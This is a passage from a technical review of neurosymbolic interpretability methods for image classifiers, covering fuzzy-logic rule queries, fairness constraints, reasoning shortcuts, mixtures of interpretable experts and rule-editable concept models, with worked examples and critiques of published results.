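3. The user writes a formula with these predicates, and the program computes its degree of truth.
4. If the user doesn't like the result, they add a rule to the knowledge base, which is the list of formulas the network should satisfy. The program then trains the network from its current weights to make the formulas truer.

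The user repeats the cycle until satisfied. Unlike TCAV, which scores one concept at a time, the system lets the user combine concepts. But the user has to think of the formula, because the system only tests rules, while some other methods extract them from a network.

### Arithmetic for "and", "if" and "for all"

Suppose that for one photograph the probes give 0.9 for "striped" and 0.8 for "equid" (a member of the horse family), and the network gives 0.3 for "zebra". The rule to check is

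$$\forall x\,\big(\text{Equid}(x) \wedge \text{Stripe}(x) \rightarrow \text{Zebra}(x)\big)$$

In this work, "and" is usually multiplication, so "equid and striped" has a truth value of $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. "If $a$ then $b$" is the Reichenbach implication, $1 - a + ab$. With $a = 0.72$ and $b = 0.3$, the rule has a truth value of $1 - 0.72 + 0.216 = 0.496$ for this photograph.

When $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1, the formula agrees with ordinary logic because the implication is false only if $a$ is true and $b$ is false. For values in between, the result can be odd. If the network gives a photograph 0.5 for "zebra", then "if it is a zebra, it is a zebra" has a truth of only 0.75. For the same statement, the Kleene-Dienes implication, $\max(1-a,\,b)$, gives 0.5, and the Łukasiewicz implication, $\min(1-a+b,\,1)$, gives 1. A degree of truth is therefore not a probability, and one can't interpret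 it without knowing which definitions were used.

"For all" combines the truths $t_1, \dots, t_n$ of the rule on $n$ images:

$$1 - \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - t_i)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the plain average, and a larger $p$ gives exceptions more weight. For three photographs with truth values of 0.98, 0.9 and 0.496, the result is 0.79 with $p = 1$ and 0.70 with $p = 2$, and it approaches the lowest value, 0.496, as $p$ grows. Wagner's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Reasoning About What Has Been Learned*, uses this formula as the standard meaning of "for all" and sets $p$ to 2 in the image experiments.

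Here, "for all" covers only the images fed to the network, whereas in logic it can cover infinitely many things. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024) point out this difference in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, which presents the results of the earlier work as a way of aligning AI systems with human values. The paper argues that people should state their corrections in formal logic because natural language is too ambiguous.

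### Asking a network about zebras

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez tried the method on GoogLeNet, one of the networks in the original TCAV experiments. They trained probes for stripes, dots, zigzags and equids, each with 150 positive and 150 negative images. The thesis adds the safeguard of discarding any concept whose probe is less than 85% accurate.

Over 3,000 ImageNet images, the rule that every striped equid is a zebra had a truth of 0.98. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez conclude that the network classifies any horse-like object with stripes as a zebra. With $p = 2$, a truth of 0.98 allows very few exceptions, since two images that broke the rule completely would bring it below 0.98.

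However, an implication is also true whenever its "if" part is false. A photograph of a teapot satisfies the rule because a teapot is not a striped equid, so on 3,000 photographs of teapots the rule would have a truth close to 1 however the network classified zebras. Neither paper reports how many of the images showed striped equids, so the 0.98 is hard to interpret. The framework lets a user avoid this problem by restricting "for all" to images that meet a condition, such as containing a striped equid.

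A high truth value also doesn't show that the network uses the concept, because a query only checks whether two outputs go together. TCAV's derivatives do test whether the network uses it. Wagner compared the methods on 30 zebra photographs at nine layers of GoogLeNet. TCAV scores for the same concept differed greatly between layers, while the truth values stayed stable, which the thesis counts as an advantage. However, if the network is certain that a photograph shows a zebra, then $a = 1$ and the truth of "if zebra, then striped" is $b$, the output of the stripe probe. The stable values therefore show that stripes were detectable at every layer, which could be true even if the classifier ignored them.

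Querying a rule in both directions reveals more about a classifier than querying it in one. In another test, Wagner used image representations from CLIP and queried a classifier for factories on 2,000 images. The rule "if there are machines, concrete and boxes, it is a factory" had a truth value of 0.97. In the other direction, "if it is a factory, there are machines" had a truth value of 0.92, compared with 0.86 for concrete and 0.46 for boxes. The classifier evidently labels many scenes without boxes as factories.

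Queries can also confirm a suspected confounder. Wagner trained a classifier on 80 photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies didn't. The rule "if it is a wolf, there is snow" then had a high truth value, and the classifier labeled a husky in snow as a wolf. Wagner had planted the confounder, so it is safe to conclude here that the classifier relied on snow. A user who didn't suspect snow would have no reason to write that formula, and the thesis suggests using other explanation methods to find possible confounders.

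### Two ways to make a rule true

To impose a rule, the program adjusts the network's weights so that the rule's truth goes up. Write $s$, $e$ and $z$ for the values of "striped", "equid" and "zebra". The truth of the zebra rule for one photograph is then

$$T = 1 - se\,(1 - z)$$

and its derivatives at $s = 0.9$, $e = 0.8$ and $z = 0.3$ are

$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial z} = se = 0.72, \qquad \frac{\partial T}{\partial s} = -e(1-z) = -0.56, \qquad \frac{\partial T}{\partial e} = -s(1-z) = -0.63$$

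Raising "zebra" makes the rule truer, but so does lowering "striped" or "equid". If all three values move by a tenth of their derivatives, "zebra" rises to 0.37, "striped" falls to 0.84 and "equid" falls to 0.74. The truth of the rule rises from 0.50 to 0.61, partly because the system is now less sure that the animal is a striped equid. Taken to the extreme, the rule becomes completely true if "zebra" reaches 1, and equally if "striped" drops to 0 and "zebra" stays at 0.3. (Actual training changes weights instead of these values directly, so the values can't move independently.)

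Lowering "striped" is sometimes correct. If the photograph shows a brown horse behind a fence, the stripe probe was wrong and the network was right not to classify the animal as a zebra. The rule only implies that the three values are inconsistent, so something else has to determine which of them is wrong.

The choice of formula affects which value changes. With the Kleene-Dienes implication, only the larger of $1-a$ and $b$ affects the result. In the example these are 0.28 and 0.3, so the whole gradient goes to "zebra". If "zebra" were 0.2, the whole gradient would go to the concepts instead. Wagner prefers the product formulas because they spread the gradient over all the values.

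The Reichenbach implication also has a weakness. Most photographs contain neither a striped equid nor a zebra, so $a$ and $b$ are both close to 0. The derivative for raising $b$ is then close to 0, while the derivative for lowering $a$ is close to 1. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) shows that most of the gradient therefore goes into lowering the "if" part, even though the rule is already true. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) calls this the corner problem and proposes passing the implication through an S-shaped function to make the gradient much smaller in such cases. Setting $p$ to 2 in "for all" also helps, because it multiplies each image's gradient by $1 - t_i$, which is zero for images that already satisfy the rule.

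Freezing the probes, which means keeping their weights fixed during retraining, limits how the network can satisfy the rule. The effect depends on what else is free to change:

- If the probes can change, the stripe probe can simply stop reporting stripes. The rule becomes truer and the network may classify every photograph as before.
- If the probes are frozen but the layers before them can change, the network can still alter the representation that the probe reads. Laguna and colleagues move a representation along a probe's direction on purpose, to correct a concept. Retraining could move it the opposite way as a side effect.
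- If the probes and all the layers before them are frozen, no concept value can change for any image. Only "zebra" can move, which is what the user wanted.

When the probes read the last layer before the classifier, freezing everything up to that layer leaves only the classifier's own weights to train, and a single layer of weights may not be able to express the rule. For example, a weighted sum of two concept values can't single out the images in which exactly one of the two concepts is present.

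### Teaching the network that a quagga is not a zebra

The quagga was a South African animal with a brown striped coat that died out in the 19th century. GoogLeNet detected stripes and an equid in a picture of one and classified it as a zebra. Zoologists would agree, since they regard the quagga as a kind of zebra, but Wagner and d'Avila Garcez supposed that a user wanted a different answer. They added probes for "black and white" and "colorful" and imposed this rule:

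$$\forall x\,\big(\text{Equid}(x) \wedge \text{Stripe}(x) \wedge \neg\text{BlackAndWhite}(x) \rightarrow \neg\text{Zebra}(x)\big)$$

The rule's truth rose from 0.09 to 0.94 after five iterations of retraining. For the quagga, the value of "zebra" was now 0.08, while "equid and striped" still had a truth of 0.97. The last number is the most reassuring because it shows that, for this picture, the network satisfied the rule by changing its answer and not by ceasing to detect the stripes. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez don't specify which weights they froze, so it isn't clear whether their setup guaranteed this.

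The truth value of 0.09 is puzzling because, with $p = 2$, it requires at least 83% of the images to break the rule to some extent. Very few images in an ordinary sample of ImageNet would show striped equids that aren't black and white. The test therefore probably used a narrow set of images, so the rise to 0.94 may be weak evidence about other photographs.

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez criticize ordinary retraining because it often makes networks lose what they had learned. They don't report whether their network could still recognize zebras in evening light, which can make a white coat look orange, or whether its accuracy on the other ImageNet classes changed. The experiment also relied on a hypothetical user, so it shows that the mechanism works but not that people could write suitable rules.

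Training a network to follow a rule does not guarantee that it will. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose a stricter test that searches for tiny changes to an image that make the network break a rule. Their example is "if it is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". A change can break this rule by making the network miss the stop sign, or by making a probe detect red on a sign that is now gray. They expect concepts to be easier to attack than the logic connecting them, because concept predictions are noisy. Their paper describes the method and some theory but includes no experiments.

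### Rules about fairness

*Neural-Symbolic Integration for Fairness in AI* (Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) applied the same cycle to decisions about people. Its predicates are the network's outputs and the groups people belong to, so it needs no probes.

The first experiment used simulated loan applicants, 5,000 women and 5,000 men, whose true creditworthiness had nothing to do with gender. The simulated records understated the women's errors, and a network trained on them learned to treat the two groups differently. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez sorted the women and the men into five levels of true quality and imposed one rule per level:

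$$\forall x \in F_i,\; y \in M_i:\; \text{Default}(x) \leftrightarrow \text{Default}(y)$$

Under this rule, the model should predict default for a woman at level $i$ exactly when it does for a man at level $i$. Retraining reduced the disparity from 0.64 to less than 0.001. The paper calls this figure "disparity impact", but it seems to be the gap between the groups' average scores. It can't be the disparate impact the paper defines elsewhere, because that is a ratio that equals 1 when the groups receive favorable decisions equally often.

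The second experiment used real records on income, credit risk and reoffending. Nobody knows the true quality of the people in these datasets, so the program ranked them by the network's own scores and matched each fifth of one group with the corresponding fifth of the other. Before the rules were added, the disparate impact ratio was at most 0.4 on every dataset, below the common threshold of 0.8. After retraining, the networks passed the fairness thresholds on all three datasets. They were also 7.1% more accurate on average than an earlier network with built-in fairness constraints. The system needs a person's gender or race only during training, so a bank wouldn't have to ask its customers for this information when using it.

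Matching people by the network's scores changes the meaning of the rule, which now pushes the two groups towards equal outcomes overall (demographic parity), even if one group repays loans more often. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge that definitions of fairness can contradict one another, but writing the definition as a formula at least lets other people read it and object to it.

The formula also requires more than equal rates. Suppose the network predicts default for half the women and half the men at one level. The predictions then differ in half of all woman-man pairs, so with a plain average the rule is only half true. It is completely true only if everyone at that level gets the same prediction.

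### Reasoning shortcuts

In the gradient example, the network could satisfy a rule by changing what "striped" meant. This is a reasoning shortcut, a general problem in which a network satisfies its rules and gives the right answers using concepts that don't mean what their names suggest. Marconato, Teso and colleagues analyzed the problem in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023).

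Suppose a network has to learn the concepts "striped" and "horse-shaped" without labels for either. It gets photographs of zebras, tigers, horses and frogs, each labeled as zebra or not zebra, and the rule that an animal is a zebra exactly when it is both striped and horse-shaped. The table shows two sets of concept values the network could learn, with "striped" first and "horse-shaped" second.

| Animal | Intended values | Swapped values | Zebra? |
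|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Yes |
| Tiger | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | No |
| Horse | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | No |
| Frog | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | No |

In the swapped version, the output named "striped" detects horse shapes and the one named "horse-shaped" detects stripes. All the answers are right and the rule is completely true. But if a user sees that "striped" is 0 for a tiger and correctly changes it to 1, the network will classify the tiger as a zebra.

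There are many more shortcuts like this one. Zebras must get the values 1, 1, but each of the other three animals can get any of the three remaining pairs. That makes $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ possible assignments, only one of which is intended.

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four conditions, and each of them suggests a remedy:

- *The rules* may leave the concepts' meaning open. Here the rule treats "striped" and "horse-shaped" alike, so they can trade places. A second task that reuses a concept can prevent this. If the network also has to learn that a tiger is striped and cat-shaped, "striped" must be 1 for tigers, which rules out the swap.
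- *The training data* may lack the cases that would tell the concepts apart. If the photographs showed only zebras and frogs, both concepts could simply mean "has fur". Tigers and horses make that impossible, because both have fur and neither is a zebra.
- *The training objective* may reward only right answers. Adding labels for "striped" reduces the 27 assignments to 4. Another option is to require the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts, so that different animals need different values. That leaves 6, including the swap.
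- *The architecture* may let every concept depend on the whole image. If one part of the network sees only a patch of the animal's coat and another sees only its outline, just the intended assignment remains. This requires knowing in advance where each concept is visible.

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, and the system of Wagner and d'Avila Garcez has them from the start, because the user's example images serve as labels for the probes. A rule can distort a concept only when the network is retrained on that rule, so one easy precaution would be to run the example images through the retrained network and check that the probes still classify them correctly.

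Wagner's thesis describes a network that satisfied its rules but still made many wrong predictions. It had to learn who was an ancestor of whom among 17 people, from 22 facts about parents and general rules such as "every parent is an ancestor". After the first round of training, the rules had a truth of 1 and the network had found every real ancestor, but only 43% of the ancestor relations it predicted were correct. The rules in that round did not penalize false ancestor relations enough, so the network could satisfy them by predicting far too many relations.

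Queries exposed the problem. Wagner tested a rule that the network had not trained on, that nobody with two parents has a third, and its truth was only about 0.37. Over the next two rounds, Wagner added this rule and others that imply who is *not* a parent or ancestor. The share of correct predictions rose to 84%, while the network still found 91% of the real ancestors. Over the same rounds, the overall truth of the rules fell from 1 to 0.91, so anyone judging the network by that number would have preferred the worse version. (Part of the fall may come from the added rule itself. As printed, it doesn't require the three parents to be different people, so even a correct family tree would break it.)

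### A reviewer's objection

In a review published by the journal *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence*, an anonymous reviewer of the 2024 paper thought it was going in the right direction but called its originality limited. The reviewer's one "big issue" was that communicating through concepts works only if the network's concepts match the user's, and the review named leakage and reasoning shortcuts as two reasons they might not. Citing Marconato and colleagues, the reviewer added that shortcuts are common and affect logic tensor networks specifically. Shortcuts are especially worrying when users correct a model, because a rule the user adds may not have the intended effect.

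In the published paper, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez respond that reasoning at the symbolic level can fix shortcuts in the network. They expect that people can reduce the risk by comparing the learned concepts against each formula's degree of truth, but they offer no experiment to support this. The degree of truth is also the wrong measure on its own, since a shortcut by definition makes the rules true. The family tree example suggests a better approach, querying rules that the network has not trained on, but this works only if the user thinks of a rule that the shortcut breaks.

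The paper mentions leakage only when citing a model designed to prevent it. Yet extra information in a concept can distort queries even without retraining. For instance, if a "striped" probe has learned to detect zebras, "everything striped is a zebra" will appear true of the network, because the probe won't respond to striped shirts.

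## Mixture of interpretable experts: reading rules out of a black box

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez's system tests only the rules that a user thinks of. In *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) instead extract formulas from a trained network so that a person can check them for mistakes.

Most concept-based models use a single function to map concepts to answers for the whole dataset. Ghosh and colleagues suppose that a trained network (the "black box") contains several simple models, each of which works for some of the inputs. Their method builds a series of small models called experts and gives each one only the images it can explain well. Together these form a mixture of interpretable experts (MoIE), and a residual network handles the remaining images.

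### Route, interpret, repeat

Write the trained network as $f^0(x) = h^0(\Phi(x))$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the representation and $h^0$ the final layers. The representation stays fixed throughout. Probes turn it into a list of concept values $c$, and the program discards any concept whose probe scores below 70% on held-out images. Each round $k$ then has three steps:

1. *Route.* A selector $\pi^k$, which is a neural network, reads the concept values and gives the probability that this round's expert should take the image.
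2. *Interpret.* The expert $g^k$ predicts the class from the concept values alone. The program trains it together with the selector to match the outputs of the current network, $f^{k-1}$.
3. *Repeat.* The residual $r^k = f^{k-1} - g^k$ is the part of the output that the expert doesn't reproduce. On the images the expert didn't take, new final layers learn to approximate this residual from the same representation. This gives $f^k$, the network for the next round.

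The rounds stop when the experts cover at least 90% of the images or the residual network's accuracy falls below 70%. A new image goes to the first expert whose selector gives it a probability of at least 0.5, or to the last residual network if none does.

Coverage is the average probability with which the selector sends the $m$ training images to the expert:

$$\zeta(\pi^k) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^m \pi^k(c_j)$$

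The selector and expert minimize

$$\frac{1}{\zeta(\pi^k)} \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \ell\big(f^{k-1}(x_j),\, g^k(c_j)\big)\; \pi^k(c_j) \prod_{i=1}^{k-1}\big(1 - \pi^i(c_j)\big) \quad \text{subject to } \zeta(\pi^k) \geq \tau^k$$

Here $\ell$ is the mismatch between the expert and the network. The factors after it give the probability that all the earlier experts' selectors reject an image and this expert's selector accepts it. The minimum coverage $\tau^k$ prevents the selector from accepting only a few easy images. Suppose the first expert's errors on four images are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. The average error is 0.3 for all four, 0.13 for the first three and 0.1 for the first two. If the minimum coverage is 0.75, the selector should accept the first three and leave the fourth for the next round.

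### From a truth table to a formula

The experts are logic explained networks, which Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Explained Networks*, define as neural networks that take human-readable concepts as inputs and provide logical formulas for their outputs. Ghosh and colleagues use a version from Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, which learns how relevant each concept is to each class. For concept $j$, let $\gamma_j$ be the sum of the absolute weights on the connections leaving that input. Its relevance is

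$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\gamma_j/T}}{\sum_l e^{\gamma_l/T}}$$

where a lower temperature $T$ makes the differences between concepts sharper. The layer divides each relevance by the largest one and multiplies the concept values by the results, so an irrelevant concept has almost no effect on the rest of the network.

Training adds a penalty proportional to the entropy of the relevances, $-\sum_j \alpha_j \log \alpha_j$. The entropy is highest when all concepts are equally relevant and zero when only one matters. A concept therefore keeps its relevance only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

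Suppose an expert for "zebra" has four inputs, "horse-shaped", "striped", "savanna" and "daylight", with $\gamma$ values of 3.0, 2.8, 2.6 and 0.5. With $T = 1$, the relevances are 0.39, 0.32, 0.26 and 0.03. Dividing by the largest gives 1, 0.82, 0.67 and 0.08. The method drops concepts below 0.5 from the formula, which leaves three. It then rounds their values to 0 or 1 for each image and records the expert's answer:

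| Image | Horse-shaped | Striped | Savanna | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on the savanna | 1 | 1 | 1 | Zebra |
| Zebra in a stable | 1 | 1 | 0 | Zebra |
| Horse on the savanna | 1 | 0 | 1 | Zebra |
| Horse in a stable | 1 | 0 | 0 | Not a zebra |
| Tiger in a forest | 0 | 1 | 0 | Not a zebra |
| Lion on the savanna | 0 | 0 | 1 | Not a zebra |
| Frog in a pond | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not a zebra |

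Each "zebra" row becomes a list of conditions joined by "and", and "or" joins the rows. With $H$, $S$ and $V$ for the three concepts, this gives

$$(H \wedge S \wedge V) \vee (H \wedge S \wedge \neg V) \vee (H \wedge \neg S \wedge V)$$

which simplifies to $H \wedge (S \vee V)$. In words, the expert classifies an animal as a zebra if it is horse-shaped and is either striped or on the savanna. A person who reads this can see that the savanna is a shortcut, without having suspected it beforehand.

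The table has no row for a striped animal on the savanna that isn't horse-shaped, such as a striped hyena. The formula is false for that case because it includes only the rows with the answer "zebra", but nobody has checked how the expert would classify a hyena. On real data, Barbiero and colleagues also leave out rare rows. They add rows in order of how many images each one covers and stop when the formula's accuracy on validation data no longer improves.

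Ghosh and colleagues write a separate formula for each image. The program starts with only the most relevant concepts and sets all others to zero. It then restores the others in order of relevance until the expert gives the same answer as it did with every concept. Different experts use different concepts for the same class. For the bay-breasted warbler, only one expert used the solid belly pattern and only one used the gray legs. For malignant skin lesions, one expert combined a blue-whitish veil with signs of regression, while another used irregular streaks and dots.

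Formula length depends heavily on the original network. For the rhinoceros auklet, an expert extracted from a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, needed 6 concepts on average. One extracted from ResNet101, a larger relative of ResNet18, needed about 80. Barbiero and colleagues put the limit of what a layperson can understand at about nine terms.

Long formulas are also fragile. De Santis and colleagues found that models predicting from Boolean rules had error rates near 100% on two image datasets with over 100 concepts, because one wrong concept makes a long "and" formula false. Ghosh and colleagues' experts avoid such failures because their networks make the predictions and the formulas only describe them.

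### Accuracy, and the images left over

The table compares each original network with the experts and with the hybrid post-hoc bottleneck of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, which also has a residual. The bird and animal figures are accuracies, and the medical figures are AUROCs.

| Task (network) | Original | Experts only | Share covered | Experts and residual | Hybrid post-hoc bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
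| Birds (ResNet101) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 90% | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Birds (vision transformer) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Animals (ResNet101) | 0.89 | 0.87 | 91% | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Animals (vision transformer) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 94% | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 94% | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Fluid around the lungs, X-rays | 0.91 | 0.87 | 98% | 0.86 | 0.87 |

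Over all images, the system scores 2 to 5 points below the original network. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the experts don't compromise the original network's performance, but the "experts only" column leaves out the images that no expert took, which tend to be the hardest. The system also scores slightly below the hybrid bottleneck on every task except ISIC. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this gap to the hybrid's residual, which learns from the whole dataset to correct the interpretable part's mistakes, whereas their own residual handles only the leftover images.

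They also report that the original network does badly on the leftover images, which suggests that these images are simply hard. But difficulty can't fully explain the result for the vision transformer on animals. The original network was right 99% of the time, so even if all its mistakes were among the 6% of images left over, it would have been right on about five in six of them. The table implies that the residual was right on only about half. These figures are rough because of rounding, but rounding can't explain the difference, so the residual seems to have lost some of the original network's ability through repeated retraining. Sending the leftover images back to the original network would be an easy fix.

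A person can correct the experts' concepts, as in any bottleneck model. In a simulated test, a program replaced the most relevant concept values with labels from the dataset. For the vision transformer on birds, correcting 20 concepts on the images handled by the last two experts raised accuracy from 91% to 96%. As in the earlier bird experiments, the labels describe the species, which inflates the gain. Later experts tend to receive harder images, so a person can use the routing to choose which cases to check. The selector also uses the concept values, so a correction could send an image to a different expert.

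In the follow-up *Distilling BlackBox to Interpretable models for Efficient Transfer Learning*, Ghosh, Yu and Batmanghelich (2023) adapt the experts to chest X-rays from a new source. They assume that rules about concepts change less than raw images do when, for example, the scanner changes, so they retrain the concept predictor for the new images and then fine-tune the experts.

### Birds on the wrong background

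Ghosh and colleagues used Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures, to test whether the formulas could expose a shortcut. Most landbirds in the training pictures appear in front of forest or bamboo, and most waterbirds in front of oceans or lakes. A network trained to tell them apart correctly classified 96% of waterbirds on water but only 67% of waterbirds on land. For a waterbird misclassified as a landbird, the extracted formula included "forest".

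Their repair changes the network, not the formula (some other systems let users edit the rules directly). It uses metadata normalization, a method from Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Metadata Normalization*. Metadata here means extra information about an image, in this case its background. For each number $f$ in a layer's output, the method fits a regression. With one background variable, this is

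$$f = \beta_0 + \beta_X X + \beta_y\, y + r$$

where $X$ is 1 for a forest background, $y$ is 1 for a landbird, and $r$ is whatever the regression leaves unexplained. The method subtracts $\beta_X X$ and passes the rest to the next layer. Suppose $f$ averages 5 for landbirds in forests, 3 for landbirds on water, 3 for waterbirds in forests and 1 for waterbirds on water. Then $\beta_X$ and $\beta_y$ are both 2. Subtracting 2 from every forest image leaves 3 for landbirds and 1 for waterbirds, whatever the background.

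The regression has to include the label $y$ because $y$ correlates with the background. If nearly all the training pictures showed landbirds in forests or waterbirds on water, a regression without $y$ would attribute almost the whole difference of 4 to the forest. Subtracting that effect would also remove the information about the bird.

The label is not needed after training, but Lu and colleagues' formula still requires $X$. A deployed classifier would therefore need a person or another model to supply the background of each new photograph. The method also needs large training batches. *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models* (2022) found that the method worked much worse with batches of 200 and proposes a penalty-based version that doesn't depend on batch size.

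A companion paper, *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023), compares the repair with other methods by their accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. Ordinary training scored 63.7%, and GroupDRO, which concentrates on the worst group during training, scored 90.6%. The repaired network scored 94.4%, and the experts extracted from it scored 93.7%.

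The last figure is doubtful. The same table gives those experts an average accuracy of 91.0%, and worst-group accuracy can't be higher than the average. The papers also report that the experts' accuracy on waterbirds is 89% to 91%, depending on the background, so their true worst-group accuracy may be no better than GroupDRO's, though it is still well above 67%.

Formulas extracted from the repaired network no longer included any backgrounds. The companion paper calls this step verification, but the method guaranteed the result. After the repair, the probes for the backgrounds scored below 70%, and the program discards concepts with scores that low before it trains the experts, so the formulas could not have included "forest" even if the network still relied on it.

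The evidence that the repair worked is therefore that the background probes became less accurate and the model became more accurate on waterbirds on land. The probe results are the weaker evidence. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that it is hard to train a probe that doesn't also use features correlated with its concept, so a "forest" probe may partly detect landbirds. A linear probe can also miss nonlinear traces of the background, which Lu and colleagues look for using distance correlation.

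No user took part in the experiment, and the researchers knew which backgrounds were misleading. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that people could use the formulas to interact with a model, but do not explore this.

### What a matching formula describes

An extracted formula can differ from the expert it describes. Barbiero and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of test cases in which the formula and their logic network gave the same answer. It was 99.9% for identifying bird species, 99.6% for telling odd handwritten digits from even ones, 90.9% for classifying countries as electoral democracies, and 79.1% for predicting whether patients would survive after intensive care. If the bird figure treats each of the 200 species as a separate yes-or-no question, a formula that was never true would match about 99.5% of the answers, which makes 99.9% less impressive than it looks.

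Rounding is one source of disagreement. Values of 0.51 and 0.99 for "striped" fall in the same row of the truth table, but the network may treat them differently. Dropped concepts are another source, because "daylight" in the worked example still reaches the network at 8% of its value.

The expert can also differ from the original network, and Barbiero and colleagues' fidelity figures don't measure this difference. Suppose a network recognizes zebras by their upright manes, but "mane" isn't on the concept list. If every zebra in the data also has stripes, an expert that uses "striped" can match all the network's answers. Its formula would predict those answers correctly but give the wrong reason for them. Part of the expert's training loss rewards correct labels instead of agreement with the network, so the expert may learn rules that the network never used.

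How much this matters depends on what the formulas are for. If the experts replace the original network, a user needs formulas that describe the experts. In the Waterbirds experiment, however, the researchers used an expert's formula to diagnose the original network. Removing the influence of the background raised accuracy on waterbirds on land, which supports the diagnosis.

Ghosh and colleagues offer two further tests. When they set the ten most relevant concepts to zero, the accuracy of the experts for the vision transformer on birds fell by 53%, compared with 28% and 42% for two bottleneck models. This shows that the experts rely on those concepts, but not that the original network does. The second test, completeness, trains a small network to rebuild the original network's representation from the concept values, then has the original final layers classify the result. With ten concepts,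 the experts scored 0.9 and a post-hoc bottleneck scored 0.75, where 1 means matching the original accuracy. But because the small network has 1,000 neurons per layer and is trained for this task, a high score shows that the concepts contain enough information to identify the species, not that the original network uses them.

A model that closely imitates a network can also be much less accurate than the network at the original task. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a linear model to imitate a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The linear model explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs but only 67% of the variation in the actual costs. The network itself explained 87% of the variation in costs, and a linear model trained directly on the data explained 78%.

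*NeuroRule* (2026) evolves sets of rules that imitate a network and reports that short ones may even generalize better than the network, especially on unfamiliar kinds of data. That helps someone who wants a good classifier, but rules that outperform the network can't be an exact account of how it works.

Some later work tests the network itself instead of a copy. *FACE* (2025) removes the most important concepts from the network's own representation step by step and measures how much accuracy falls. It then adds them back to a blank representation to see how quickly accuracy recovers. *Prophecy* (2025) writes rules in terms of which neurons are on or off, and can pass them to Marabou, a program that tries to prove properties of neural networks. These rules describe the network's computation, but a list of neurons is much harder to read than a concept like "striped". *Checking extracted rules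 in Neural Networks* (2025) analyzes the computational complexity of deciding whether a rule holds for every possible input, which agreement on a test set can't establish.

Other researchers build networks that need no separate explanation. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, make concepts part of the network, so that one can trace each concept's contribution to a class's score. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) argues that extracting rules after training always leaves a gap between the rules and the network. Its networks are exactly equivalent to a formula if every neuron meets a certain condition. Otherwise, the method measures the approximation error.

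Ghosh and colleagues' selectors are ordinary neural networks, so even exact formulas for the experts would not explain why an image went to one expert rather than another. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their mixture of experts. *Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (2022) describes a version with an interpretable selector, so the whole prediction can be read as a concise formula. Another version keeps a black-box model for cases the interpretable experts can't handle. On a retail task, about 40% of cases could go to an interpretable expert without loss of accuracy.

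## Models whose decision rules users can rewrite

Some models compute their answers from rules, so a person can change the answers by rewriting a rule. Editing a formula extracted from a network doesn't change the network's answers, because the formula only describes the network. For the horse in the striped blanket, correcting a concept value would fix the answer for that photograph, while adding "and not wearing a blanket" to the rule would affect every later photograph as well.

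Teso and colleagues see rule editing as an advantage because changing one clause can correct many cases, and the consequences are clearer than those of reweighting a feature or a training example. They also warn that rules from several experts can conflict, so a system needs a way to resolve them.

### A new rule for every image

A model can compute its answer from a rule without being editable. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the deep concept reasoner, which generates a new rule for each input, so users have no fixed rule to rewrite. It builds on concept embedding models, so each concept has both a list of numbers and a truth value. For each class, two small networks take the lists as input. One determines whether a concept appears in the rule, and the other determines whether it is negated. The model then evaluates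 the rule using only the truth values.

Suppose the values for a photograph of a banana are 0.7 for "soft", 0.2 for "round" and 0.9 for "yellow", and the networks produce the rule "not round and yellow". "Not round" is then 0.8, and because "and" takes the smaller value in this model, the truth of "banana" is also 0.8. For a green banana, the networks might produce the rule "not round and not soft". A user who rewrote the first rule would change only the record of that answer and would not affect how the model classifies the next photograph.

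Barbiero and colleagues assemble a formula for each class by rounding the rules from the training images and joining them with "or". They acknowledge that the formula may not match the model's exact reasoning, and editing it would not change the model.

Because the system generates the rule after predicting the concepts, the rule can also adapt to errors in those predictions. In one synthetic test, an example belongs to one class if three concepts are all true and to the other if all are false. When the system wrongly detected only the second and third concepts as true, it generated the rule "not the first, but the second and the third". That rule fits the mistaken values perfectly but doesn't correctly describe either class.

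### A rulebook and a selector

Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, keep the rules in a fixed list that a person can read. Their concept-based memory reasoner learns a small rulebook for each class. In every rule, each concept has one of three roles: positive (it must be present), negative (it must be absent) or irrelevant. For a new image, a neural network called the selector gives each rule $s$ a probability $p(s \mid x)$, and the answer is

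$$p(y = 1 \mid x) = \sum_s p(s \mid x) \prod_i t_{s,i}$$

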